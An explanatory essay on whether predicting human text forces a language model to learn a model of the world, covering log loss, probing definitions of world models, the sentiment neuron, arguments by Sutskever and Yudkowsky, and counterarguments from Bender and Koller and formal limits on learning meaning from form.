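# Text as a projection of the world: what predicting human writing requires a model to learn

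## What a text predictor is trained to do, and what the claim says

A text predictor is a system that takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all start out as text predictors. Their developers first train them on trillions of tokens of text to give a high probability to the token that comes next, and later train them to answer questions or follow instructions. Researchers disagree about what a system has to learn to predict text well. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that text is a projection of the world, so a system that predicts it well must have learned something about the world behind it. Much of the disagreement is about what "projection", "well" and "learned" mean, and all three can be defined fairly exactly.

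### Log loss

Suppose a story has five characters and the next token is the name of one of them. A predictor with no information favoring any of the names gives each a probability of one fifth. The training penalty, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and the loss here is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, whichever name appears. A predictor that gave the right name a probability of 0.8 would have a loss of about 0.32 bits.

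Confidence can also increase the loss. If the same predictor spreads its remaining 0.2 evenly over the other four names and one of those is correct, the loss is 4.32 bits. Over many such stories, a predictor whose favourite is right 80% of the time averages 1.12 bits if it puts 0.8 on the favourite and 1.74 bits if it puts 0.99 on it. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the real frequencies.

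Training consists of computing this loss at every token of a huge collection of text and adjusting the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the average falls. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, set out what the average contains. If p is the true distribution of texts of n tokens and q is the model's, then

average loss per token = (entropy of p + divergence of q from p) / n.

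The entropy is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no training can remove. The divergence is the extra loss caused by the model's imperfect predictions. The ideal predictor is a hypothetical system with zero divergence, so it has the lowest average loss that the text permits. It still can't predict everything. If a story reports the toss of a fair coin and nothing earlier indicates the result, the ideal predictor has a loss of one bit on that result.

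The ideal predictor also has unlimited computing power, which real ones lack. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". The writer may have just picked some primes, multiplied them and written the product down first. The predictor has only the product and must factor it, which computer scientists often assume is intractable when the number is the product of two large random primes. Predicting a text can therefore take more skill than writing it, and a model of any given size will fail once the numbers are large enough.

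In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of an English text and found that their uncertainty fell as they saw more of the preceding text, up to about 100 letters. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, made a similar measurement with four base models, which are trained only to predict text and not yet to act as an assistant. On 500 old books and 500 long scientific documents, the loss kept falling as the preceding text doubled in length twelve times, though each doubling helped less than the one before. Shuffling chunks of the earlier text, while keeping the words inside each chunk in order, made it less useful to the models. Text far back in a book, and the order it came in, therefore still helps predict the next sentence. The measurement doesn't establish whether the useful information is the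 plot, the argument or only the author's habits of phrase.

### What "projection" means

The word "model" is harder to define than "loss". The survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition of a world model. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, the term usually means something that predicts the effects of actions and so supports planning. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposed a weaker definition, which suits the question about text because it concerns only whether a network represents the state of the world.

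Their scheme begins with a world W, which can be arbitrarily large and messy. An observation function turns W into data. For text, this function covers the whole process by which events become writing. Somebody notices something, forms a belief about it and puts it into words, and somebody else collects the result. Much of the information about the world is lost along the way, so "projection" here means a mapping from the world to text that keeps only some of that information.

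As the network computes a prediction from the text, it produces internal states, which are long lists of numbers. Suppose M is a drastically simplified version of the world W, perhaps a single number. The network contains a world model if a simple function can compute M from the internal states and get at least approximately the same answer as simplifying W directly. The condition is φ(W) = g(f₁(α(W))), where α is the observation function, f₁ is the network's computation up to its internal states, g is the function that computes M from those states, and φ is the direct simplification. Both φ and g have to be simple. A complicated enough g could do all the modelling by itself, and its success would reveal little about the network. Researchers often use a linear function for g and train it on examples. Such a function is called a probe.

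The standard illustration comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. The network received no labels showing which reviews were favourable, yet the value of one of its 4,096 internal units tracked the sentiment of the review. A threshold on that unit sorted film reviews from another website into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy. A classifier using all 4,096 units did only slightly better, at 92.88%. Li and colleagues fit this "sentiment neuron" into their scheme.

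| Part of the scheme | In the sentiment neuron |
|---|---|
| World W | The world in which people wrote the reviews, including the writers and their emotions |
| Observation function α | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| Data | The text of the reviews |
| Prediction | The next character |
| Internal states | The values of the network's units |
| Simplified world M | The sentiment of the writer |
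| Direct simplification φ | A person's labelling of the sentiment |
| Reading function g | Taking the value of one unit |

The reviews are about products such as hammocks and trousers, but the network models the writer's state of mind. Radford and colleagues suggested that it learned sentiment because sentiment is so useful for predicting the rest of a review. The same network did poorly at judging how similar in meaning two captions were when they described scenes such as a sea turtle hunting for fish. The researchers thought it unrealistic to expect better from training on product reviews.

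Li and colleagues add conditions that exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as "learned" only if no comparably simple function could have read M straight off the input. This can exclude even a network that contains a faithful copy of the world, because the network might only be passing on its input. Suppose the world is a smooth deterministic system described by n numbers, and the data are successive measurements of just one quantity. Each measurement leaves out almost everything about the system, but by a theorem of the mathematician Floris Takens, 2n + 1 measurements in a row are generally enough to reconstruct a faithful copy of the whole system. Text raises the same worry, since counts of which words occur near each other already carry some facts about the world. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) argues for this as a rival explanation of probe results.

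Whether the sentiment neuron passes depends on what counts as the input. It passes easily if the input is raw bytes, because no single byte reveals a reviewer's mood. But Radford and colleagues also list an older classifier, trained with labels on short runs of words, that scored 91.87% on the same film reviews. Short runs of words evidently reveal much of the writer's mood. The surprising part is that the network gathered this information into one number without any labels.

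A world model is "emergent" if no simple function can read M off the output either. Finding sentiment inside a network whose task was to report it would be no surprise. A world model is "causal" if changing it changes the output to match. This condition matters because a network has so many internal states that a probe may well pick out a feature of the world that the network never uses. The sentiment neuron meets this condition. When the researchers held its value at 1, the network wrote favourable reviews, and when they held it at −1, the network wrote unfavourable ones with an occasional cheerful sentence. Li and colleagues speculate that researchers can hope to find at most a "local" world model in general-purpose language models, one that works on some kinds of input and not on others.

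Under this definition, predicting accurately is not enough to count as having a model. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table, but it would be odd to say it has a model of the game.

### Three claims in one

The statement that predicting text requires modelling the world combines three claims, each of which can be true when another is false. The claims are that text contains information about the world, that predicting text well requires this information, and that trained networks contain it.

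Whether text contains a given piece of information about the world depends only on the observation function, not on the network. If two different worlds would have produced exactly the same writing, no reader can tell from the writing which is real. Takens's theorem shows that information missing from a projection can sometimes be recovered. But it assumes a fixed law and the same noise-free measurement every time, and human writing meets neither condition.

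A text can contain information that doesn't help predict it. The date on a letter fixes the day of the week, but if nothing in the rest of the letter depends on the weekday, working it out doesn't improve prediction. When information does help, the improvement can be calculated. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) does this for an artificial case in which a hidden variable determines whether the text gives the correct answer to a question or one picked at random. With five possible answers and even odds between the two cases, a predictor given the correct answers but not the hidden variable has an average loss of 1.77 bits, compared with 1.16 bits for one given both. Learning to represent the hidden variable can therefore reduce the loss by up to 0.61 bits, provided that the earlier text contains some clue to it.

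Such an incentive does not guarantee that a network will learn what prediction requires. When a text gives a large number and then its prime factors, the number determines the factors and predicting the next token requires them, but beyond some size no network of practical dimensions will find them. Cao and Vempala do prove that, for one common type of network, minimising log loss at a suitable size yields a model whose output is indistinguishable from the training text to any test of bounded size that examines a fixed number of tokens at a time. But their theorem concerns outputs, and Li and colleagues define a world model by internal states.

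The training objective also does not show that a language model lacks a world model. People sometimes say that a language model is "just" predicting the next token and so cannot be modelling anything. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that this confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is still doing arithmetic. This argument removes a reason for thinking that networks lack world models, but finding out whether they have them still takes probes and interventions.

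### Which models can serve as evidence

The best current assistants are not a clean test of what predicting text teaches a model, because they have learned from much more than text. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that model's training data included over 10 trillion tokens of text, over a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video, with some of the audio and video in the form of transcripts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company also trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes a similar mixture. If such a model knows that limes are closer in colour to grass than to plums, it may have learned this from photographs. If it reasons well about a physical problem, the skill may come from being rewarded for right answers rather than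 from predicting the next word of human text.

Evidence about what text alone can teach should therefore come from base models, or at least from models trained only on text. But the text a base model learns from is not always ordinary human writing. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building an openly published family of models. The base model first learns from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then from 100 billion tokens of selected material, to which the developers deliberately added instructions and worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. Training as an assistant, including reinforcement learning, comes afterwards. The company Arcee AI reports in *Trinity Large* that most "base" releases contain some instruction data, so it published an early version of its own model, TrueBase, without any. TrueBase comes from the first 10 trillion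 tokens of a 17-trillion-token run, for which the company's data supplier generated over 8 trillion tokens by machine, so other models very probably wrote at least some of its training text.

Older and smaller text-only models are a cleaner test of what can be learned from text alone, but they are weaker predictors. Success in such a model is good evidence that text was enough, while failure is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because a better predictor trained on the same text might have succeeded.

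Sutskever argues that a system that predicts human writing well enough must model the writers, their beliefs and the world they describe. Some critics say that many different worlds would have produced the same text, so predicting the text, however well, can't identify the real one. Others say that a text predictor learns a model of people writing, including their mistakes and inventions, which is different from a model of the world.

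## The view that predicting text requires modelling the world behind it

Sutskever gave the best-known statement of this view in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive. In Alan Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever says that a network learning to predict the next word has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text" if it is to compress the statistical correlations in text really well, even though it may appear to learn only those correlations. He says the text "is actually a projection of the world".

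### Compression and resolution

A predictor can compress text. If a sender and a receiver both run the same predictor, the sender can transmit a long text in almost exactly as many bits as the predictor's total log loss on that text, not counting the space needed to store the predictor. Training that lowers the loss therefore also shortens the compressed text.

Sutskever told Huang that this idea goes back to OpenAI's beginnings. In 2016 nobody knew how to make a network learn something useful from data without labels, and he believed that good compression would do it. He reasoned that a system that compresses data really well must "extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". He took the sentiment neuron, which had formed without any labels, as early confirmation.

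The secrets he has in mind concern both the writers and the world. He lists people's hopes, dreams and motivations, their interactions, and the situations they are in. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month, he said that to understand the statistics of text, one has to ask what in the world creates them. He answered that people partly create them, and that thoughts, feelings and ideas help create people's behaviour. He thought a network could deduce all of these from next-token prediction.

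He also told Huang that the network's representation gains resolution as its predictions improve. GPT-4 predicted the next word more accurately than its predecessor, so in his view it understood more, much as a reader who can name the culprit at the end of a detective novel has understood the plot. But a model's average loss can also fall because it has become better at spelling names or laying out web pages, without representing the people in a story in any more detail. The claim is more plausible for a model that already predicts spelling, grammar and layout about as well as possible, because any further improvement has to come from something else.

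### Why predicting can be harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) borrowed another phrase from Sutskever, that to predict text is to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow". He was answering people who think that a network trained on human text can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. He replied that writing text and predicting it are different tasks, and that predicting is often harder.

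Some of his examples are mathematical. The internet probably contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves, so the predictor faces the factoring problem that Cao and Vempala describe. Another example is a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns a text into a short string by a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can choose a word, compute its hash and write the hash first, but a predictor that sees only the hash has to recover the word.

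In other examples, the writer reports something they observed. Scientists run an experiment and report the outcome in the results section, whereas the predictor has to anticipate what they found. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a medical case in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A report describes a patient who developed confusion and tremors on the third day in hospital, and then begins to state the level of ammonia in the patient's blood. The doctor copies down a measurement, but the predictor has to guess it, and gives 70% to "elevated" and 20% to "normal". The next word is "normal", so training adjusts every parameter very slightly to make that word more likely in this context.

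One normal result doesn't show that 70% was a bad estimate, since "elevated" may well follow in 70% of reports that read the same up to that point. A better understanding of medicine lowers the loss only where the earlier text distinguishes patients with high ammonia from the others.

Yudkowsky's remaining examples are about the writer. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes detailed knowledge of that person. An actress who could reproduce someone's errors would not necessarily be as error-prone herself. People also spend hours writing texts that the network must predict with a fixed, fairly small number of computing steps per token. In his last example, somebody asked to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Yudkowsky imagines a mind that hears the first three words, has perhaps read everything the speaker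 ever posted, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Assigning such a high probability to a word that took no skill to say would require extraordinary skill.

The difference comes from how training scores the answer. Yudkowsky contrasts text predictors with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces examples and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first network succeeds with any realistic example, so it could pass the hash test by generating a word and hashing it, while a text predictor has to find the word the writer chose.

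The examples differ in what they require the predictor to know. Factoring requires mathematics, "mongo" requires knowledge of one speaker, and only the results section and the medical report directly require knowledge of the things the text describes. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) describes a variant in which doctors write case histories of a new disease that none of them understands. Patients who farm bats arrive with a cough and later develop a fever. A predictor can do fairly well by noticing that "cough" and "fever" often occur together, but to keep improving, the newsletter argues, it must eventually form a theory of the disease. Modelling the doctors' beliefs would not be enough, because the doctors have no beliefs about how the disease works.

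### The argument in steps

The argument that Sutskever and Yudkowsky share can be written as five steps and a conclusion.

1. Facts that a text has not stated, about events or about the writer, affect how the text continues.
2. The earlier part of the text contains clues to some of these facts.
3. A predictor that uses the clues therefore has a lower average loss than one that ignores them.
4. Training that lowers the loss far enough produces a network that uses the clues.
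5. A network uses the clues by forming internal states that correspond to the hidden facts.
6. So a network that predicts text well contains a model of the writer and of the world.

Step 1 is hard to deny. The essay *Implications of predicting the next token* (2026) gives the example of keyboard layouts. Someone typing on a Dvorak layout hits different wrong keys from someone using the usual QWERTY, so one typo is a clue to the layout, and the layout affects the next typo. Almost anything about a writer or a situation can leave traces like this.

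Step 2 holds for some facts and fails for others. The same essay mentions stories in which the next word is the name of a character who last appeared before the text the model can see. The best possible prediction then assigns well-judged probabilities to plausible names. Other clues are present in the text but unusable in practice. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses pseudorandom generators, short programs that turn a secret key into a long string of digits. An observer with unlimited computing power could find the key from the digits, but an observer with a realistic amount could not distinguish a strong generator's output from chance. "Contains clues" therefore has to mean clues that a network of feasible size could use.

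Given usable clues, step 3 is a matter of probability theory. If h stands for the possible states of the hidden fact, the ideal predictor's probability for the next token is

P(next | earlier text) = Σₕ P(next | h, earlier text) × P(h | earlier text).

The predictor weights each possible state by its probability given the earlier text. In an invented example, half the patients in a set of reports have liver failure, which the reports don't mention. The word to be predicted is "elevated" in 90% of their reports and 10% of the others, and otherwise it is "normal". Earlier, each report describes the patient as jaundiced or not jaundiced, and this matches the state of the liver in 80% of cases. A predictor that doesn't use this description assigns each word a probability of 0.5 and has an average loss of 1 bit. After "jaundiced", the probability of liver failure is 0.8, so the probability of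 "elevated" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Using the description lowers the average loss to 0.83 bits. A predictor given the state of every liver would have an average loss of 0.47 bits.

A predictor incurs the extra loss if its probabilities don't change with the remark, but it can avoid that loss without any concept of a liver. A table with two entries, 0.74 after "jaundiced" and 0.26 after "not jaundiced", has the same 0.83-bit loss as the most knowledgeable physician working from the same report, though nothing in the table corresponds to liver failure. Step 5 therefore doesn't follow from the first three steps and needs a separate argument.

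The best argument for this view is that an estimate of the patient's condition is more compact than a table. With twenty such yes-or-no remarks, the table needs more than a million entries, and most of the combinations will never occur in the training text. A network that combines the remarks into a single estimate of the patient's condition can use it to predict the ammonia level, the treatment and the outcome, even for patients with new combinations of symptoms. Log loss doesn't itself depend on compactness, but real networks have a limited number of parameters, and developers want them to predict text they have not seen. Both of these favour a reusable estimate over a table.

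However, economy doesn't guarantee that the network will represent the process that produced the text. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computation could predict the grid by running the rules, but one with limited computation does better by learning what kinds of objects emerge, such as patterns that glide across the grid, and how they behave. Limits on computation can therefore lead a predictor to learn structure that differs from the rules that generated the data. This weakens Sutskever's statement that the network learns a representation of the generating process, though objects on the grid are still part of the world that a model might represent.

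*Implications of predicting the next token* has a similar example with a language model. The prompt looks like a Python session in which somebody has loaded a program for identifying authors, and the model completes it with an author's name. The model can't be internally running Python and a program that doesn't exist, so it must have learned some less computationally demanding substitute for the process the text implies. The essay discusses two broad possibilities, that language models represent human authors or that they represent whatever causal processes produce text. It leans towards the second, because these models can also continue the output of computer programs, which nobody typed. But training is too opaque, according to the essay, for anyone to be sure which strategy a network has learned.

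Dubois (2026) argues in *From Tokens to States* that language models are a degenerate special case of world models, rejecting the opposition between language models, which predict tokens, and world models, which simulate reality. If so, every language model is a world model of some sort, and we can't tell from the label whether a particular one represents liver failure.

Step 4 is the least secure, because training may not find a network that uses the clues. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) argue that teacher forcing, the usual training method, can fail to learn an accurate predictor on certain classes of tasks. Teacher forcing gives the network the true preceding text at every step instead of its own earlier output. They propose training networks to predict several tokens at once.

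How much a clue improves prediction across the whole training set also matters. Suppose a predictor that knows nothing about the speaker gives "mongo" a probability of one in a million. Raising this to 20% saves about 17.6 bits, but only once, which is negligible over a trillion tokens. A large network could also make this saving by memorising the sentence, without learning anything about the speaker. A model is more likely to learn facts about disease or human motives, because they affect an enormous number of texts. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this limit on their argument. They say training on human text imposes no fundamental ceiling, but that nobody knows whether language models in particular will learn the patterns needed to automate science.

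### Whether the task is "harder than being a human"

Yudkowsky ends his essay with a stronger claim. He calls it a mathematical truth that these networks' training task is "harder than being an actual human", and infers that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the essay that human brains also work partly by minimising errors in predicting sensory input. Without limits on resources, that task is as hard as predicting the internet, since if text reflects the whole universe, so does the light that reaches the retina. Kulveit mentions a friend who helped analyse data from the Large Hadron Collider, which required a human brain to predict the combined results of a very large number of particle collisions.

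Kulveit argues that we can compare tasks only if we also set a standard of performance, and that even then the comparison tells us little. People could not predict text as well as GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 could not predict sensory input well enough to live as a person. A phone can store a random number of fifty thousand digits, which no human can remember, but nobody infers much about the phone's intelligence from that. Kulveit considers it more important to ask how a system uses its limited resources. Imitating the process that led to a systematic human error is often the least resource-intensive way to predict it, while predicting random errors is like predicting lottery numbers. A network may also have discovered clever methods while learning to predict, or learned them from text in which people had already written them down. Kulveit expected a mixture of the two.

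Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only the narrower point that being human is not enough to solve the prediction task, so it is wrong to argue that imitating people can't produce abilities beyond theirs. In the later discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a defender argued that a network's loss can still fall once it reaches roughly human ability, so the pressure to improve continues. Another commenter observed that the same is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this. Kulveit agreed that training still rewards improvement beyond the human level, but held that the comparison with being a human doesn't validly support that conclusion.

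On the narrower reading Yudkowsky is right, but his point is then weak evidence that text predictors model the world. Chess also keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, and a chess program can become superhuman without representing anything outside the board. Text is different because unstated facts about people and events affect it and leave clues in it, as steps 1 and 2 describe. A reviewer in the same discussion made a related criticism of the title, arguing that showing the training task is prediction doesn't show that the resulting network is a predictor rather than an imitator, since a task can produce systems that work in various ways.

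The comparison with brains can also support Sutskever's side. Astral Codex Ten points to predictive coding, the neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. The best way to predict what you will see, hear and feel when you meet a tiger is to know about tigers. If this theory is right, learning by prediction can produce a model of the world, since it has done so in people. Whether text can replace the senses depends on how much information about the world each preserves.

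### How far the learned model generalises

By November 2025 Sutskever had left OpenAI and was running his own company, SSI. In Patel's second interview with him, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he still described the training data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". But he now said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this the most fundamental problem. He compared them with a fifteen-year-old, who has seen only a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make. In one of his examples, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, and when told about the second, brings back the first.

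The later remark is in tension with what he told Huang but doesn't contradict it. In 2023 he was describing what a network learns as it gets better at predicting text, and a network can have a low average loss on text like its training data while its knowledge of many subjects remains shallow. However, a network should cope with a patient unlike any in the case histories if it has learned how the disease works, but not if it has learned only which words accompany which symptoms. If models generalise badly, this suggests that a good part of their success at prediction comes from something more like the table than like the physician's understanding.

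It is less clear how much this shows about text prediction itself, because the models Sutskever was describing had also gone through reinforcement learning. He thought this stage might have caused some of the failures, since companies choose the training tasks with benchmark scores in mind. He compared the result to a student who has practised competitive programming for ten thousand hours and has become good at little else. He also found it very hard to tell how a model relies on its original training text. When it makes a mistake, the reason may only be that the text happened to say little about that point.

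## The view that text leaves the world underdetermined

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) described language as a projection before Sutskever did, but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Climbing towards NLU*, they argued that what people write is a projection of what they want to communicate, and that reconstructing their intentions from the words alone is "hopeless". Their argument is one version of the worry that text leaves the world underdetermined, because different worlds could have produced the same writing.

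Bender and Koller use "form" for the strings of a language, without the situations in which people used them. They define meaning as a relation between an expression and something outside language, above all the speaker's intention. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a listener to open a particular window, and understanding the sentence consists of working that out. They claim that a system trained only on form doesn't get enough information to learn this relation.

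### The octopus

Their main thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, living alone on separate islands and typing messages to each other through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It starts with no English and can't see either island, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it predicts B's replies very accurately. It also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts and can partly replace one another. But it has never seen a coconut, so if someone laid several objects in front of it, it couldn't tell which one "coconut" refers to.

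The octopus cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk about island life goes well, because any friendly and coherent reply will do. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the building instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus can't build the catapult, since it doesn't know what the words stand for. It may notice that the message resembles earlier ones about mangoes and nails, and send the reply B used to give to those, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept the reply, but only because she reads a meaning into it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus fails here, because a useful answer requires an accurate mapping between words and things. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it a similar request.

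The octopus's inability to pick out a coconut follows almost directly from the set-up, but its failure to help with the bear doesn't. The claim that it would fail is a prediction about what a text predictor will write, so it depends on what text the predictor has learned from. People have written a great deal about bears, sticks and improvised weapons, and a system trained on all of it may be able to combine it into good advice without having held a stick. Today's assistants answer such requests sensibly, though many have also learned from images.

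Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant. People constantly form new intentions about changing circumstances, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But it wouldn't need to memorise pairs if it could estimate the situation behind the messages and work out a reply from that, as Sutskever thinks a good predictor does. The thought experiment therefore doesn't rule out his view, but it does raise the question of how much the messages reveal about the situation.

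### What a perfect learner can miss

Bender and Koller's second example, which is easier to make precise, is a language model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, the code-sharing website, and then asked to run a program. The code describes computations but doesn't show their results. Colleagues objected that much of this code includes unit tests, which state what output a piece of code should give. Bender and Koller accepted that a model might learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They count this as partial grounding, a connection between words and things that doesn't depend only on other words.

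In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much even a perfect learner could learn from such tests. Their learner can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context and always gets the right answer, which is far more help than real text gives. After finitely many questions, it must choose a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't ask questions, must then decide from the representations whether two expressions have the same value in any context where both can occur.

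Whether a learner can work out from text which expressions have the same value depends on a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as "2 + 6" does in simple arithmetic. The learner can then go through all possible strings in a fixed order, stop at the first one with the same value as the expression it is studying, and use that string's position in the order to represent the expression. "2 + 6" and "4 + 4" lead to the same string, so they get the same number. These numbers capture exactly which expressions are equal, but not the fact that eight is a quantity.

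Expressions in most programming languages can change their value with the context, and Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages in which this makes the learner fail. Each program contains a function that checks whether a number n is below a certain limit. The program's text gives n but not the limit, which may be infinite. If it is infinite, the check always gives "True", so calling the function means the same as writing "True". Suppose the check has given "True" for every value the learner has tried, up to n = 1,000. The limit could be infinite or 1,001. The learner must form the same representations in both cases because it has received the same answers, yet if the limit is 1,001, the check gives "False" from n = 1,001 onwards. Some finite limit fits all the answers no matter how many questions the learner asks before it stops.

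This underdetermination is real, but it has little to do with text in particular. A person who could run the function on only finitely many numbers would be in the same position as the learner, although a person who could look up the limit would not. The result also depends on n having no maximum. With a maximum, the learner could find the limit in a few questions by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues also allow no errors, whereas a text predictor is barely penalized for errors on numbers larger than any it will meet. They note that they have proved nothing about natural languages, but they expect a similar result to hold there because words such as "she" and "that" also change what they refer to.

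Context-dependence also seems to make meaning harder for real networks to learn. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) trained language models on an artificial logical language, then removed the language's strong transparency without changing anything else. The models became substantially worse at reproducing the relations of meaning. This shows that strong transparency matters in training as well as in a proof, but not that learning meaning is impossible without it.

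### How much a single utterance reveals

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, approach the question through probabilities, so their result allows for partial success. They borrow an example from Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" and means that someone should bring him one. Let M be the meaning a speaker intends, U the utterance, and C the context, which covers everything else that speaker and listener share, from their surroundings to the earlier conversation. Then

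H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning, in bits, for someone who has only the utterance. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains for a listener who also knows the context. The second is the uncertainty that the context removes. People usually understand each other, so Cheng and Cotterell assume that the first term is small. If it is, nearly all the uncertainty about what an isolated utterance means comes from the missing context.

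Their first theorem turns this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. Suppose there are |M| possible meanings, and a decoder recovers the right one from some representation of the utterance with probability p. Then

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1),

where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the decoder is right. Because p appears on both sides, one has to search for the largest value that satisfies the inequality. The proof combines Fano's inequality, a standard result linking uncertainty to errors, with the fact that processing an utterance can't add information about its meaning. The limit therefore applies to the internal states of any network, however much text it has learned from.

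In the simplest case, an utterance has five equally likely meanings and gives no clue to which is intended. The uncertainty is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and log₂(5 − 1) is 2. With p = 0.2, H₂(p) is about 0.72, and the right side is 1 − (2.32 − 0.72)/2 = 0.2. No other value of p satisfies the inequality, so accuracy can't exceed 20%, which is what guessing achieves. The limit is often much looser. If the utterance narrows the five meanings to two equally likely ones, the best decoder is right half the time, but the theorem only rules out accuracy above about 83%. Since no model can exceed the limit, how far a model falls below it is more informative than the fact that it stays below.

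Cheng and Cotterell tested the theorem on Mandarin, whose speakers often drop a pronoun that the context makes clear. They used 904,996 short lines from television subtitles, each with exactly one pronoun, stated or dropped. Speakers dropped it in 20.3% of the lines. They ran a sample of the lines through six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, three trained on text alone and three on text and images. They then trained small networks to predict the intended pronoun from the models' internal states. A simple baseline, which takes the pronoun from the line if it is there and otherwise guesses "I", was right 85% of the time. None of the models did much better, although the theoretical ceiling was about 93%.

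Most of that accuracy comes from lines that state the pronoun. On lines that drop it, the baseline is right only about a quarter of the time, and the ceiling corresponds to about two thirds. But Cheng and Cotterell calculated the ceiling from 13 forms, one for each of 12 pronouns and one for a dropped pronoun, so it excludes any information in the line's other words. The models received those words but gained little from them. Larger models might gain more, but the researchers lacked the computing power to test them.

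The other test with human language came from a game in which two people look at the same three colour chips. One describes a chip, for example as "darkish red", and the other has to click on it. In 38,975 rounds, the listener chose the right chip with all three in view. The models had only the description, and small networks trained on their internal states had to estimate the colour to within a fixed distance. The ceiling was 70%, and every model stayed below it. "Darkish red" may mean the darker of two reds, which nobody can tell from the phrase alone. There were too many descriptions to calculate the remaining uncertainty by counting, so Cheng and Cotterell estimated it from the errors of a trained classifier, and a better classifier could yield a higher ceiling.

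### When the text supplies the context

These limits apply to people too. Someone who reads a single subtitle without the scene or the lines before it has no more to go on than the network. A text predictor, however, normally reads much more than one line, and the earlier conversation is part of what Cheng and Cotterell call context. If T is the earlier text and S is everything in the context that nobody wrote down, the uncertainty for a predictor that has read T is

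H(M | U, T) = H(M | U, T, S) + I(M; S | U, T).

The last term shrinks as the earlier text reveals more about the unwritten circumstances. Cheng and Cotterell mention a speaker who asks a companion for chewing gum after they have had dinner together. A novel would probably have described the dinner. Authors writing for strangers know their readers can't see what they see, so they have good reason to include the necessary context. Subtitles accompany pictures and the colour descriptions accompany chips, so both leave out far more than a novel or a textbook does. The theorem is correct for isolated utterances, but it doesn't limit what a predictor can learn from long documents to 93% or 70%.

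*Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap* (Corielli, 2026) shows that even the ideal predictor can be badly misled when the text so far is not sufficient. Text is sufficient if someone who has read it would learn nothing more about the next token from also knowing the facts, the writer's aims and all the other circumstances of writing.

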